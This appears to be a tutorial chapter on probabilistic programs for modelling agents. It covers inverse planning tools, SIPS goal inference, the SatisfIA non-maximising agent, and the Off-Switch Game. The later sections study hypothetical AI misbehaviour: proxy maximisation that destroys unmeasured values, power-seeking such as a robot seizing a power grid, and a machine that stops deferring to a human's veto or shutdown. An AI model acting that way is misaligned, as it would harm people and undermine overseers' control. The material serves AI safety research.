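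The researchers tested the method on simulated agents, including Naive and Sophisticated discounters, a myopic agent, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Because the researchers had chosen the rewards, they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones, which was not possible in the 2016 experiments. Learning the planner sometimes recovered the rewards better than assuming the wrong bias did. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network introduced errors that far outweighed this benefit, even when the method was given some of the rewards, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better.

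The size of that loss reflects the networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as neural planners did. A better network would still need the assumptions about known rewards or near-optimal behaviour, because the theorem holds for any learning method. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise that combines known human biases with flexible learning.

With the search budgets of Jacob and colleagues, for example, the modeller specifies the kind of limit and infers its size from the data. In one test, they used this method to infer people's destinations from their routes. But each parameter added in this way multiplies the number of possible agents. Ten possible budgets would turn the 200 agents in the procrastination program into 2,000, and the observer would have to solve a planning problem for each.

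## Choosing a language and an inference method

A program that takes a minute to edit may take days to run if it has to solve 2,000 planning problems. Whether an agent program is quick to change therefore depends on how long it takes to run and maintain, as well as to write.

Tenenbaum, one of memo's designers, told MIT that researchers have to run a model after every change to see what to fix, so a slow model also takes longer to write. Before memo, models of people reasoning about each other could take weeks to write and days to return results. Tenenbaum thinks work that once took a year might now take a week, but this is a developer's impression, not a timed comparison.

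*Probabilistic Programs as an Action Description Language* (Brafman, Tolpin and Wertheim, 2023) gives a more concrete example of how a PPL reduces what the modeller has to write. A swarm of locusts crosses a nature reserve of nine cells, moving twice a night and eating half the plants in each cell it reaches. The managers can spray one cell a night, and the spray needs a whole day to work, so they have to predict where the swarm will rest. In RDDL, a specialised language for planning problems, the modeller must add a layer of variables for each move the swarm makes in a night. In a PPL, a loop handles the moves, so going from two moves to ten means changing one number.

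However, the PPL version in the paper is pseudocode, while the RDDL version is working code. A short description also doesn't make the planning problem easier to solve. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that the more a language can express, the harder it is to reason about its programs. They expect methods based on sampling and gradients to handle such programs, but they leave much of the work on planning algorithms to future research.

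### Why exact enumeration slows down

Suppose a hiker on an open 5-by-5 grid has ten moves left. On each move she chooses one of four directions, and because she may slip to either side, each choice can lead to three squares. That makes 12 possibilities per move and 12^10, or about 62 billion, possible journeys. A computer that checks a million journeys a second would need about 17 hours to check them all.

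With caching, the work falls to 25 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 steps, one for each combination of square, direction, landing place and time left. A longer horizon is then cheap, but a more detailed state is not. If the hiker can carry objects, and each one is either in her bag or not, every object doubles the number of states:

| Problem | Steps with caching | Time at a million steps a second |
|---|---|---|
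| Ten moves | 3,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| Twenty moves | 6,000 | 6 milliseconds |
| Ten moves, 10 objects | 3.1 million | 3 seconds |
| Ten moves, 20 objects | 3.1 billion | 52 minutes |
| Ten moves, 30 objects | 3.2 trillion | 37 days |

Hiding the state makes caching less effective. If the hiker can't see where she is and gets one of two possible observations after each move, her belief depends on everything she has done and seen. Before her tenth move there are (4 × 2)^9, or about 134 million, possible histories. Caching helps only when two histories lead to exactly the same belief.

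Nesting multiplies the work again. If an observer considers 200 possible agents, and each of them considers 200 possible agents in turn, there are 40,000 planning problems to solve. A third level brings the total to 8 million. When the result at an inner level is the same for every agent at the level above, caching reduces the three levels to 600 problems. This no longer works if the agents have seen different things, because each then needs its own inference.

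### WebPPL

WebPPL is still the easiest place to start, because the online book's examples run in a browser. It can enumerate or sample, and its programs can use recursion and structures of any size. Its main drawback is maintenance. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a June 2026 copy of the book's documentation, the site uses a 2019 build of WebPPL that its maintainers deliberately froze. They store the site's other software with it, so the examples don't depend on outside servers. Rebuilding the WebPPL file will probably require an old version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

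People who write larger models run into the same problem. In *My WebPPL page*, hakank lists a large collection of models and explains that he has to go back to Node version 10.22.0 to run them on his own machine. He still recommends a local installation because it is often faster than the browser, although some features, such as the graphs, then need separate packages. Getting new features is also difficult. In November 2023, J. Heitzig asked on the developers' mailing list, *webppl dev*, about a solver for systems of nonlinear equations. Two months later he asked about a better way to estimate expectations, which every planner in this style has to do.

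One advantage of the freeze for research is that an example from the book should give the same answer in five years as it does today. A language under active development may not offer that. Before memo's first stable release, its documentation warned that the language might occasionally change in ways that break existing programs.

### memo

memo also uses enumeration, but arranges the work so that a graphics processor can do much of it in parallel. The programmer declares which quantities should vary, and memo calculates a result for every combination. For Tom, whose favourite restaurant is worth 5.3 and the other 3.2, a program might look like this:

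```
@memo
def dinner[place: Places, favourite: Places](alpha):
  tom: knows(favourite)
  tom: chooses(r in Places, wpp=exp(alpha * value(r, favourite)))
  return Pr[tom.r == place]
```

The square brackets set the axes of the output array, according to the COSMOS Summer School's *memo tutorial sidebar*. With two restaurants, the array has four cells. At alpha = 1, the cells hold the familiar 89% and 11%. No cell depends on another, so the processor can fill them all at once. For the hiker, it can calculate all 100 combinations of square and direction at once for a given number of remaining moves, then use the results for the next number of moves.

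Chandra and colleagues credit this array approach for memo's speed. The memo documentation reports programs that shrank by a factor of three or more and speedups of 3,000 times or more. *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, a conference tutorial by Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, reports a typical speedup of 100 to 1,000 times over "previous approaches", and often four to five times fewer lines than handwritten code. So 3,000 seems near the top of the range. Neither source identifies the slower programs or the hardware they ran on, and part of the gain may come simply from moving to a graphics processor.

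The release page for memo has a more useful comparison. A POMDP solver takes 15 lines in memo and runs as fast as a hand-optimised solver of 200 lines. If that is typical, an expert could get the same speed without memo, and memo mainly saves the work of writing and checking another 185 lines. All these figures come from memo's developers.

Exponential growth quickly uses up even a speedup of 3,000 times. It would let the hiker carry only 11 more objects in the same running time, since 2^11 is 2,048 and 2^12 is 4,096. If each level of nesting multiplies the work by 200, the speedup allows only one more level. Memory is also a limit. With 30 objects, an array with one four-byte number for each state and direction takes about 430 gigabytes, far more than a desktop graphics card holds.

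memo can handle only finite sets of possibilities. A modeller can replace a continuous quantity with a fine grid, or an endless list of hypotheses with, say, the million shortest ones. But a grid with 100 values for each of four unknown parameters already has 100 million cells. A grid that is too coarse gives a wrong answer without any warning, so the modeller should double the number of values and check that the answer stays about the same. To fit parameters such as alpha to recorded choices, the modeller can often avoid a grid, because memo can calculate how the result changes with each parameter and move towards a better fit.

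Chandra and colleagues describe this trade-off as common to specialised languages, which restrict what a programmer can write so that the permitted programs are shorter, faster and less prone to error. For problems outside memo's range, its documentation recommends WebPPL or Gen.

### Putting a planner inside the model

Gen is a PPL that lets the user program the inference as well as the model. This is useful when there are too many possibilities to enumerate and a general-purpose sampler would waste most of its guesses. Goal inference is a good example, because the observer sees the agent take only one path, so planning for every state the agent might reach is wasteful.

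An early alternative put an ordinary route planner inside the probabilistic program. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) did this in Venture, another PPL with programmable inference. The program draws a goal, calls the planner to get a path, and adds noise to the positions along it. The planner picks random points on the map and grows a tree of connected paths from the start until it has a clear line to the goal. It then shortens the path by small adjustments. The planner can repeat this process several times and keep the shortest path, so the number of restarts and adjustments determines how well the simulated agent plans.

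To apply Bayes' rule directly, the observer would need the probability that the planner produces a particular path. The planner may make thousands of random choices along the way, and nobody can add up all the ways to arrive at the same path. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoid the calculation by always drawing a new path together with a new goal. Let g be the goal in the current guess, z its path and o the observed positions. If the program draws a new goal g' from the prior and runs the planner to get z', the standard formula for accepting the new guess becomes

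```
P(g') P(z'|g') P(o|z')       P(g) P(z|g)         P(o|z')
----------------------  x  ---------------  =  ---------
 P(g)  P(z|g)  P(o|z)      P(g') P(z'|g')       P(o|z)
```

The unknown path probabilities cancel, so if the new path fits the observations a quarter as well as the old one, the program accepts it one time in four. But the program may run the planner many times and reject the results. A second method in the paper estimates the unknown probabilities with the help of a neural network.

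In one example, a drone flies near an enclosure. When the enclosure is open at the bottom, the drone's path suggests a goal outside, since it could have flown straight in. When the bottom is closed, the same path no longer looks like a detour to a goal inside, so such a goal becomes fairly probable. Each of the paper's three examples takes under 50 lines of code because the planner is written separately in C. The examples are small, and it was still unclear how fast the method would run in larger worlds.

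### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used Gen to follow an agent step by step. They assume that it plans a little, carries out that part of the plan, then plans again. In the notation of the earlier programs:

```
var updatePlan = function(plan, state, time, goal) {
  if (covers(plan, time, state)) {
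    return plan;
  } else {
    var budget = sample(searchBudget);
    return plan.concat(search(state, goal, budget));
  }
};
```

While the plan covers the current situation, the agent follows it without further planning. When the plan runs out, or the agent reaches an unexpected state, it draws a search budget, the number of states it will examine before acting. With the settings used in most experiments, the budget averages about 38 states.

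The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. It gives each state a score f, the distance travelled to reach it plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and picks the next state to examine with probability proportional to e^(−f/γ). At γ = 0.1, a state whose route looks one step longer than another's is only e^−10 ≈ 0.00005 times as likely to be picked. Most mistakes therefore come from stopping the search too early or from a misleading distance estimate, and the agent may then carry out a whole bad plan, whereas a softmax agent makes a separate random error at each move.

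The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a set of weighted guesses and updates them as observations arrive. It works like this:

1. Draw a set of guesses, each with a possible goal and an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, move each guess forward one step. Call the planner only for guesses whose plans have run out.
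3. Multiply each guess's weight by the probability of the observation under that guess.
4. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, copy them and drop the weak ones. Then propose changes to the copies, either a new goal close to the agent's present position or a new plan from the point where the guess went wrong.
5. Add up the weights for each goal.

The proposed changes in step 4 can bring back a goal that the algorithm has lost. If a goal has a prior probability of 1% and the observer draws 100 guesses, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes that goal. Without the changes, the algorithm could not then recover it, whatever evidence came later.

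In one test, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting the two keys it needs, and gets stuck. SIPS cannot yet identify the goal when the agent picks up the key, rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent unlocks the first blue door. SIPS can infer the goal despite the agent's mistake because its simulated agents also make plans that fail.

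Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of inference that assume a softmax agent. The first computes the agent's policy by updating states picked at random. The second knows in advance which path the agent will take and concentrates on the states along it, which is impossible in real use. The table gives the share of cases in which each method's top-ranked goal was correct three quarters of the way along the path, and the average computing time per step:

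| World | States | SIPS | Softmax, random states | Softmax, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a passenger | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Maze with keys and gems | about 10^5 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Blocks that spell words | about 10^5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | about 10^30 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

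In the taxi world, where planning for all 125 states is easy, the older method was faster and more accurate at this point. In the maze and the server world, it did no better than guessing because it had not finished planning. SIPS did far better there with much less computation.

The last column is mixed evidence for SIPS as a model of behaviour. When the softmax method was given the path on which to concentrate its planning, it beat SIPS in all four worlds at the three-quarter mark. Much of SIPS's advantage over the random-state version therefore comes from avoiding unnecessary planning. Its agent model does seem to help earlier. A quarter of the way through the maze, SIPS was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the softmax method with the known path. But some of the test paths came from the same agent model SIPS assumes, with the same settings, which favours SIPS.

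Tests on other agents are therefore more informative. On paths from five people, SIPS named the right goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks, again at the three-quarter mark. Guessing would give 33% and 20%. With the blocks, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents judged distance by a cruder rule than SIPS assumed. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths and judged the agent's goal as it moved. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the softmax method that was given the path.

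All four worlds were deterministic and had at most 20 possible goals. An assistant in someone's home would have neither advantage.

### Faster sampling since 2020

The SIPS timings are six years old, and newer tools can process many more guesses at once. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) introduced GenJAX, which brings Gen's approach to graphics processors. In a test that estimated a coin's bias from 50 tosses, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for handwritten array code and 0.151 for NumPyro, another PPL. Its running time stays nearly constant as the number of guesses grows, until the processor is fully busy or runs out of memory.

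Better guesses can still save more time than faster hardware. Becker and colleagues tracked a robot on a known map from noisy measurements of its distance to the walls. Two of their methods used 200 guesses each and took 51 and 135 milliseconds. The third checked a grid of positions against the latest measurements, then guessed near the best match. It used only five guesses, took 2.4 milliseconds, and was more accurate than the other two. These methods belong to the same family of algorithms as SIPS, but they infer a robot's position instead of its goal. A search-based planner is probably harder to speed up with a graphics processor, because each guess's search stops at a different time, and graphics processors work best when every guess goes through the same steps.

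Sampling can also give usable answers to problems far too large to enumerate. In the Game of Life, simple rules turn each pattern of live and dead cells into the next. Becker and colleagues used GenJAX to look for a predecessor of a board of about a million cells, which has 2^1,048,576 possible predecessors. After 2.8 seconds, it had found one that reproduced about 93% of the target. Some 70,000 cells were still wrong, and an error of that size might matter a great deal if the cells were an agent's beliefs.

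Programmable inference also leaves more room for bugs. Samplers usually change one small part of a guess at a time, so Gen saves intermediate results and recalculates only what the change affects. If it misses something, it uses an outdated value. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues, 2026) shows such a bug causing Gen to return a wrong answer, with no error message, for a simple model with two groups of data. The paper also notes that PPLs often produce much slower code than an expert would write, and that the gap can widen as the data grow.

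Their remedy is to first turn the probabilistic program into an ordinary one that calculates the probability of a run, and then work out which parts to recalculate. This lets them prove each stage correct separately. It can also be faster. For example, when a sampler moves one data point from one group to another, their prototype can update the probability without going through all the other points. In tests by Zaiser and colleagues, the prototype's running time grew no faster than Gen's, and in some cases more slowly.

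A modeller can check any of these samplers on a version of the problem small enough to enumerate. Before trusting SIPS in a large maze, for example, the modeller could take a tiny maze, allow only a few search budgets, compute the exact goal probabilities by summing over every possible plan, and compare them with SIPS's estimates.

| Kind of problem | Suitable tool | What goes wrong | How it shows |
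|---|---|---|---|
| Small worlds, teaching, a first sketch | WebPPL | Enumeration grows too large; the software is old | One more object or level makes the page hang; installation fails on a current version of Node |
| Agents reasoning about each other, with finite choices and beliefs | memo | The array outgrows memory, or a grid is too coarse | An out-of-memory error; answers that change on a finer grid |
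| Continuous states and many similar guesses | GenJAX | Most guesses miss the plausible region | A few guesses hold nearly all the weight; repeated runs disagree |
| Goals of an agent in a world too large to enumerate | Gen with a planner inside, as in SIPS | The real agent plans differently, or the true goal drops out | Every guess gives the observed actions a very low probability |
| Any model with custom inference code | Gen or GenJAX, checked by enumeration | A bug in the inference | Often no visible sign until the modeller compares a small case with the exact answer |

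## Prototyping an agent that meets a target instead of maximising

Most of the agents so far have been models of people. SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, used the same kind of program to prototype an AI agent. Users give the agent a target for some measured quantity, and it tries to meet that target instead of maximising the quantity. The team calls such a target an *aspiration*. For example, an agent that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Jobst Heitzig leads the project, which has about 15 part-time volunteers.

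### What an incomplete measure can cost

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of why a designer might avoid maximising. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, so that true utility is x + y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best we can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If we can measure only happiness and tell a machine to maximise it, the machine raises x to 4.25 and cuts y to 0. If we started with 3 of each, our total falls from 6 to 4.25.

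Neth takes this model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proved that maximising an incomplete measure drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth points out that this doesn't always leave us worse off. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the same machine raises our total from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0. On the forum LessWrong, vojtakovarik objects that the results depend on more of any good feature always using more resources, which is almost never true. Under that assumption, cutting beauty always frees resources for happiness.

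Maximising is most dangerous when the measure is badly wrong, and a designer may not know whether it is. The SatisfIA team simulated a shopper with mistaken beliefs about how much a household values each good. With moderate errors, the plans the shopper ranked highest were also the best on average. With larger errors, average plan quality rose until about the 95th percentile of the shopper's ranking, then dropped sharply.

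A machine with a target has no reason to sacrifice beauty for happiness beyond that target. If it only has to bring happiness to 3, beauty can be as high as 3.58. But it could also meet the target by setting happiness to 3 and beauty to 0. The design therefore needs an algorithm that meets the target and a way to choose among the many plans that do so.

### One step, then two

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, with expected totals of 2 and 10, and its target is 5. Neither action alone meets the target, but the agent can meet it in expectation by choosing randomly between them. If it takes the second action with probability p, its expected total is 2(1 − p) + 10p, which equals 5 when p = 3/8. The agent therefore takes the second action 37.5% of the time, whereas a softmax agent with alpha at 1 would take it 99.97% of the time.

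When a task has several steps, the agent also has to keep track of what it can still achieve. A stripped-down version of the algorithm looks like this:

```
var position = function(x, low, high) {
  return high === low ? 0.5 : (x - low) / (high - low);
};

var act = function(state, target) {
  var under = pickUnder(state, target);
  var over = pickOver(state, target);
  var p = position(target, under.target, over.target);
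  return flip(p) ? over : under;
};

var nextTarget = function(state, choice, nextState) {
  var a = actionRange(state, choice.action);
  var s = stateRange(nextState);
  var p = position(choice.target, a.low, a.high);
  return s.low + p * (s.high - s.low);
};
```

`actionRange` and `stateRange` return the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can still reach. To compute them, the program runs the planning recursion from the online book twice, once with an agent that always takes the best action and once with one that always takes the worst. Each action gets its own target, the point in its range closest to the current target. `pickUnder` chooses an action whose target is no higher than the current one, and `pickOver` chooses one whose target is no lower. After the agent acts, `nextTarget` finds the target's relative position within the action's range and puts the new target at the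 same relative position in the new state's range.

The team's example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples.

| Situation | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| At the market | 3 | 6 |
| At home, about to walk | 3 | 6 |
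| At home, about to take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| At home, about to stay | 0 | 0 |

If the target is 2.5 apples, only the bus has a range that contains it. Suppose `pickUnder` returns staying and `pickOver` returns the bus. The targets for these actions are 0 and 2.5, so p = 1 and the robot takes the bus. The target is a quarter of the way along the bus's range, which runs from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so the robot buys three apples with probability 0.75 and six with probability 0.25. The robot gets nothing if the bus is late, so on average it brings home 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

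The robot could also combine staying with walking. Walking has its own target of 3, so the robot walks with probability 5/6, buys three apples when it does, and again averages 2.5.

Using the closest point as each action's target keeps the total from varying unnecessarily. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of 1. Either action on the first day can lead to a total of 1, so both keep that target, and the agent always ends up with one apple. If it rescaled the target to the middle of each action's range, it would end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

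### The guarantee

The team proved that the algorithm's expected total equals the target under these conditions:

- The target lies within the range that the agent can reach from the start.
- The agent's model gives the correct probabilities for what happens next.
- The task is a finite MDP in which the agent always knows the state and never returns to an earlier one. (Including the time in the state ensures that no state repeats.)

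The proof, like the planner, works backward from the last step. The low end of an action's range is the average of the low ends of the states that might follow, plus what the action adds to the total, and the high end is calculated the same way. Suppose the action's target is a quarter of the way up its range. If every possible next state gets a target a quarter of the way up its own range, the average total is also a quarter of the way up the action's range, so it equals the action's target.

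If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails without warning. If the bus actually arrives only a third of the time, the robot averages 1.25 apples instead of 2.5. When the task recurs every week, the household can correct for this by raising the next target when its stock runs low, but it can't do so when a high-stakes task happens only once.

The guarantee also covers only the average. An agent could meet any reachable target by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then maximising the total on heads and minimising it on tails. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial average temperature might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm usually avoids this by preserving intermediate targets, but if the target is at either end of the chosen action's range, the agent has to maximise or minimise from then on.

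### Choosing among the plans that meet the target

To meet a target of 6 apples, the robot must walk and buy six, as a maximiser would. With a target of 3.5, it can walk or take the bus and adjust its purchase at the market. A target range, such as 3 to 4 apples, gives it even more freedom. The design can make an agent safer only if the target leaves some slack.

The agent uses this freedom to avoid plans that look risky. SatisfIA's readme for the WebPPL version lists several penalties, each with a weight that the user can adjust. Four of them apply easily to the robot:

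- *Variance* measures how widely the total varies around its average.
- *Power* is the squared width of the range of totals that the agent can still reach.
- *Potential disorder* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the most random future that the agent could bring about.
- *Departure from a reference policy* is the relative entropy that Jarrett and colleagues used to measure the cost of leaving a default.

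The formula for potential disorder comes from *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which shows that the policy that causes the most disorder is a softmax policy with future entropy in place of utility. After choosing to walk, the robot could at most make two endings equally likely, which gives an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. After choosing the bus, it could make three endings equally likely, which gives log 3 ≈ 1.10.

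Suppose that people in the household walk on 90% of trips and take the bus on the other 10%. If we count only the first step for the last penalty, a target of 3.5 gives these scores:

| Penalty | Walk | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Power | 9 | 4 |
| Potential disorder | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Departure from the household's habit | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The bus has a higher variance penalty than walking but a lower power penalty. If these two penalties each have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, walking scores 10.25 and the bus 11.25, so the robot should prefer to walk. If the user doubles the weight on power, the scores become 19.25 and 15.25, and the bus is better. The user has to judge which weights are right, because the formulas don't determine them.

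The power penalty favours the bus because the bus often fails to reach the market, so a less reliable plan scores as safer. The penalty also measures only control over the apples. A robot that had taken over the city's power grid on its way to the market would get the same score, because it could still buy between three and six apples.

Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the lowest penalty, because the combined penalty is an imperfect measure and minimising it could have unintended consequences. They suggest using a softmax over negative penalties, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty). With β at 1 and equal weights on variance and power, the robot walks 73% of the time. They have also considered applying the penalties in sequence, discarding the worst actions under one before moving to the next, so that a good score on one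 penalty can't make up for a terrible score on another.

### Penalties that look only one step ahead

The team first tried penalties that were cheap to compute because they considered only the next action. In one test, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest up to six a day, or eat up to six. The team tried two penalties that were both meant to prevent extreme actions. The first penalised an action if its own target was far from the middle of its range. The second penalised any large change in the number of apples. An agent that minimised one of these penalties harvested as follows:

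| Penalty | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target far from the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The agent could have harvested two apples every day, but each penalty led it to harvest the maximum on two days. Even when the team added the penalties together, the agent harvested six apples on the first day. Neither penalty accounted for what the agent would have to do later.

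A one-step substitute for variance has a similar flaw. It penalises actions whose own targets are far from the current one. For the shopping robot with a target of 2.5, it favours the bus, whose target is also 2.5, over a mixture of staying and walking, whose targets are 0 and 3. But the bus plan has a variance of 4.25, compared with 1.25 for the mixture. These failures are useful results for a prototype because the world is small enough to check them by hand.

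Dima and colleagues describe versions that look ahead to the end of the task. These need more computation, and the program can calculate the true variance only if the agent's behaviour in every later situation is already specified.

### Several measures at once

Few tasks involve only one quantity. *SatisfIA*, the project's 2023 call for collaborators, describes a butler that should make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, within 10 minutes and for at most $1, and succeed at least 95% of the time. A target for the average temperature wouldn't be enough, because a butler that served half its cups at 50°C and half at 100°C would average 75°C. In the version by Dima and colleagues, a measure can also be a yes-or-no event, such as the tea being between 70 and 80°C. Its average is the probability of the event, so the user can set a target of at least 0.95.

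With one measure, the totals an agent can reach form an interval, and with two they form a polygon that may have a great many corners. Instead of working with the full shape, Dima and colleagues use a simpler one inside it, a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner gives the expected results of one complete policy.

Suppose that the shopping robot pays €0.50 per apple and €2 for the bus. These three policies form a triangle:

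- Staying at home gives 0 apples and costs nothing.
- Walking and buying six gives 6 apples for €3.
- Taking the bus and buying six gives 4 apples for €4 on average.

A target of 3 apples for €2 lies inside the triangle. The robot could meet it by choosing one of these policies at the start, with probabilities 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4, but this would again be a coin toss between extremes. Instead, the algorithm chooses step by step:

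1. Pick one candidate action freely, using the safety penalties, and one more candidate in the direction of each corner.
2. Give each candidate a copy of the target region, and shift it, and if necessary shrink it, to fit what that action can achieve.
3. Find probabilities that keep the average result inside the original target region and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. Take one of the actions, see what happens, and move its target region to fit the new state.

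Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. This avoids an exponential search through policies, though the number of states can still grow exponentially. The time for each later decision doesn't depend on the number of states. For the simplest shape of target region, the upper bound on this time grows with the fourth power of the number of measures, so going from two measures to ten multiplies the bound by 625.

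Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a bound on the search for suitable corner policies. In their experiments with random worlds, the number of policies they had to try grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. They also calculated that if the policies' results were spread evenly in all directions around the target, the search would need on average 2d + 1 policies for d measures, or 21 for ten.

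### From WebPPL to Python

The project began with reinforcement learning, but problems with the learning algorithms kept interfering with the study of how an agent should decide. The agents in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* did well on simple choices between random rewards but fell short in more complex settings. Heitzig then adapted the planner from the online book, which the team found worked much better. A planner already has a model of its world, so when it misses the target, the fault must lie in that model or the decision rule, not in incomplete training.

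The team added a new agent, `makeMDPAgentSatisfia`, to its own copy of the WebPPL agent library. The library already included grid worlds and code to display them, so the team could run the new agent in existing worlds. The agent takes a starting target, `aleph0`, and a researcher can test a different idea of safety by changing the weight of a penalty.

The new decision rule makes caching less effective. The program can still cache the reachable ranges, because they don't depend on the target. But a penalty such as the true variance depends on both the state and the target, which can take any value within a range, so stored penalties are much less likely to be reusable.

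According to the readme, the project's main code is in a separate repository. The code for the multi-measure paper (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Code for ADT2024 paper*, 2024) is in Python, and the project already planned in its 2023 call to use mostly Python. The project doesn't explain why it chose Python for its main code, but Heitzig's questions on the WebPPL mailing list suggest that he needed tools WebPPL lacked. The multi-measure algorithm also has to solve several linear optimisation problems at each step, and Python has mature libraries for that.

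### Does a target agent still maximise something?

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the team's posts about the project. One of several objections to it is that any consistent agent behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, so a non-maximising agent is impossible. The team replies that such a function always exists but may be trivial. It could assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, much like saying that Tom's only goal is to do exactly what he does. The team is concerned with whether the agent chooses its actions by searching for the maximum of a function of the world.

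Suppose that the totals of 2 and 10 in the example are both certain. An agent that minimises the average squared distance between its total and 5 always takes the first action, because 3² is less than 5². The aspiration agent mixes the two actions, which an expected-utility maximiser would do only if it were indifferent between them. We can still describe the aspiration agent as minimising the distance between its *average* total and 5, but that distance depends on its whole policy, not on any single outcome. The team's rules permit optimising some functions of a policy, such as its randomness.

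Critics also argue that an agent with a modest goal could take extreme measures to be sure of achieving it. A machine that has to make a billion paperclips might get rid of anyone who could interfere. In response, the team sets the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to make success as certain as possible. This helps, but it doesn't rule out the extreme plan. If that plan always works, an agent with a 95% target could follow it 95% of the time and do nothing otherwise. The safety penalties would have to make this unlikely.

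A related objection draws on Alex Turner's argument that agents tend to seek power even if they only look for a good enough plan, because an agent that keeps its options open can reach more of the possible outcomes. The team accepts this for agents that choose at random among good enough plans, but replies that its own agents choose by safety criteria, which can include a penalty on power. That reply depends on how well the penalty measures power, and the squared width of the reachable range would miss a robot that took over the power grid.

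The team says the approach may be necessary for safe AI but is not a complete solution. An agent given a harmful target would meet it on average as reliably as the robot buys apples, so the team also wants systems to reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, the team suggests that a human jury might have to approve each plan.

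## Testing when an assistant defers to a human

A human jury can veto a machine's plans only if the machine submits them and accepts the verdict. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have its own reason to do this. It uses a simple *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine receive the same payoff but only the human knows the goal that determines it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns more from what the human does. Once the modeller specifies how the human behaves, the machine faces a POMDP in which the human's goal is part of the hidden state.

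In the off-switch game, the machine has one action in mind. It can carry out the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the game with formulas. This program is a worked illustration with invented payoffs, in which the action is worth 2 to the human with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3:

```
var worth = function() {
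  return categorical([0.7, 0.3], [2, -3]);
};
var human = function(u) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var permits = flip(0.5);
    factor(permits ? alpha * u : 0);
    return permits;
  }});
};
var value = function(move) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var u = worth();
    return move === 'off' ? 0
         : move === 'act' ? u
         : sample(human(u)) ? u : 0;
  }}));
};
argMax(value, ['act', 'off', 'defer'])
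```

Acting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would permit the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. With alpha at 1, she permits a good action 88% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so deferring is worth 1.19. With alpha at 0.1, she permits them 55% and 43% of the time, and deferring is worth only 0.39. The machine stops deferring when alpha falls below about 0.185, because acting is then worth more.

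The machine defers only because `human` takes `u` as input. If we replace `sample(human(u))` with `flip(0.9)`, the human still permits most actions, but her choice no longer depends on what the action is worth to her. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the machine acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the machine no information about its goal.

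### How sure the machine is

The program's other main assumption is the 0.7 in `worth`. The last column of this table shows how far that number can move before the machine stops deferring:

| Human's alpha | Value of deferring at 0.7 | Machine defers if its probability of a good action is |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (never errs) | 1.40 | anything between 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 1.19 | between 7% and 92% |
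| 0.2 | 0.52 | between 47% and 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | between 54% and 66% |
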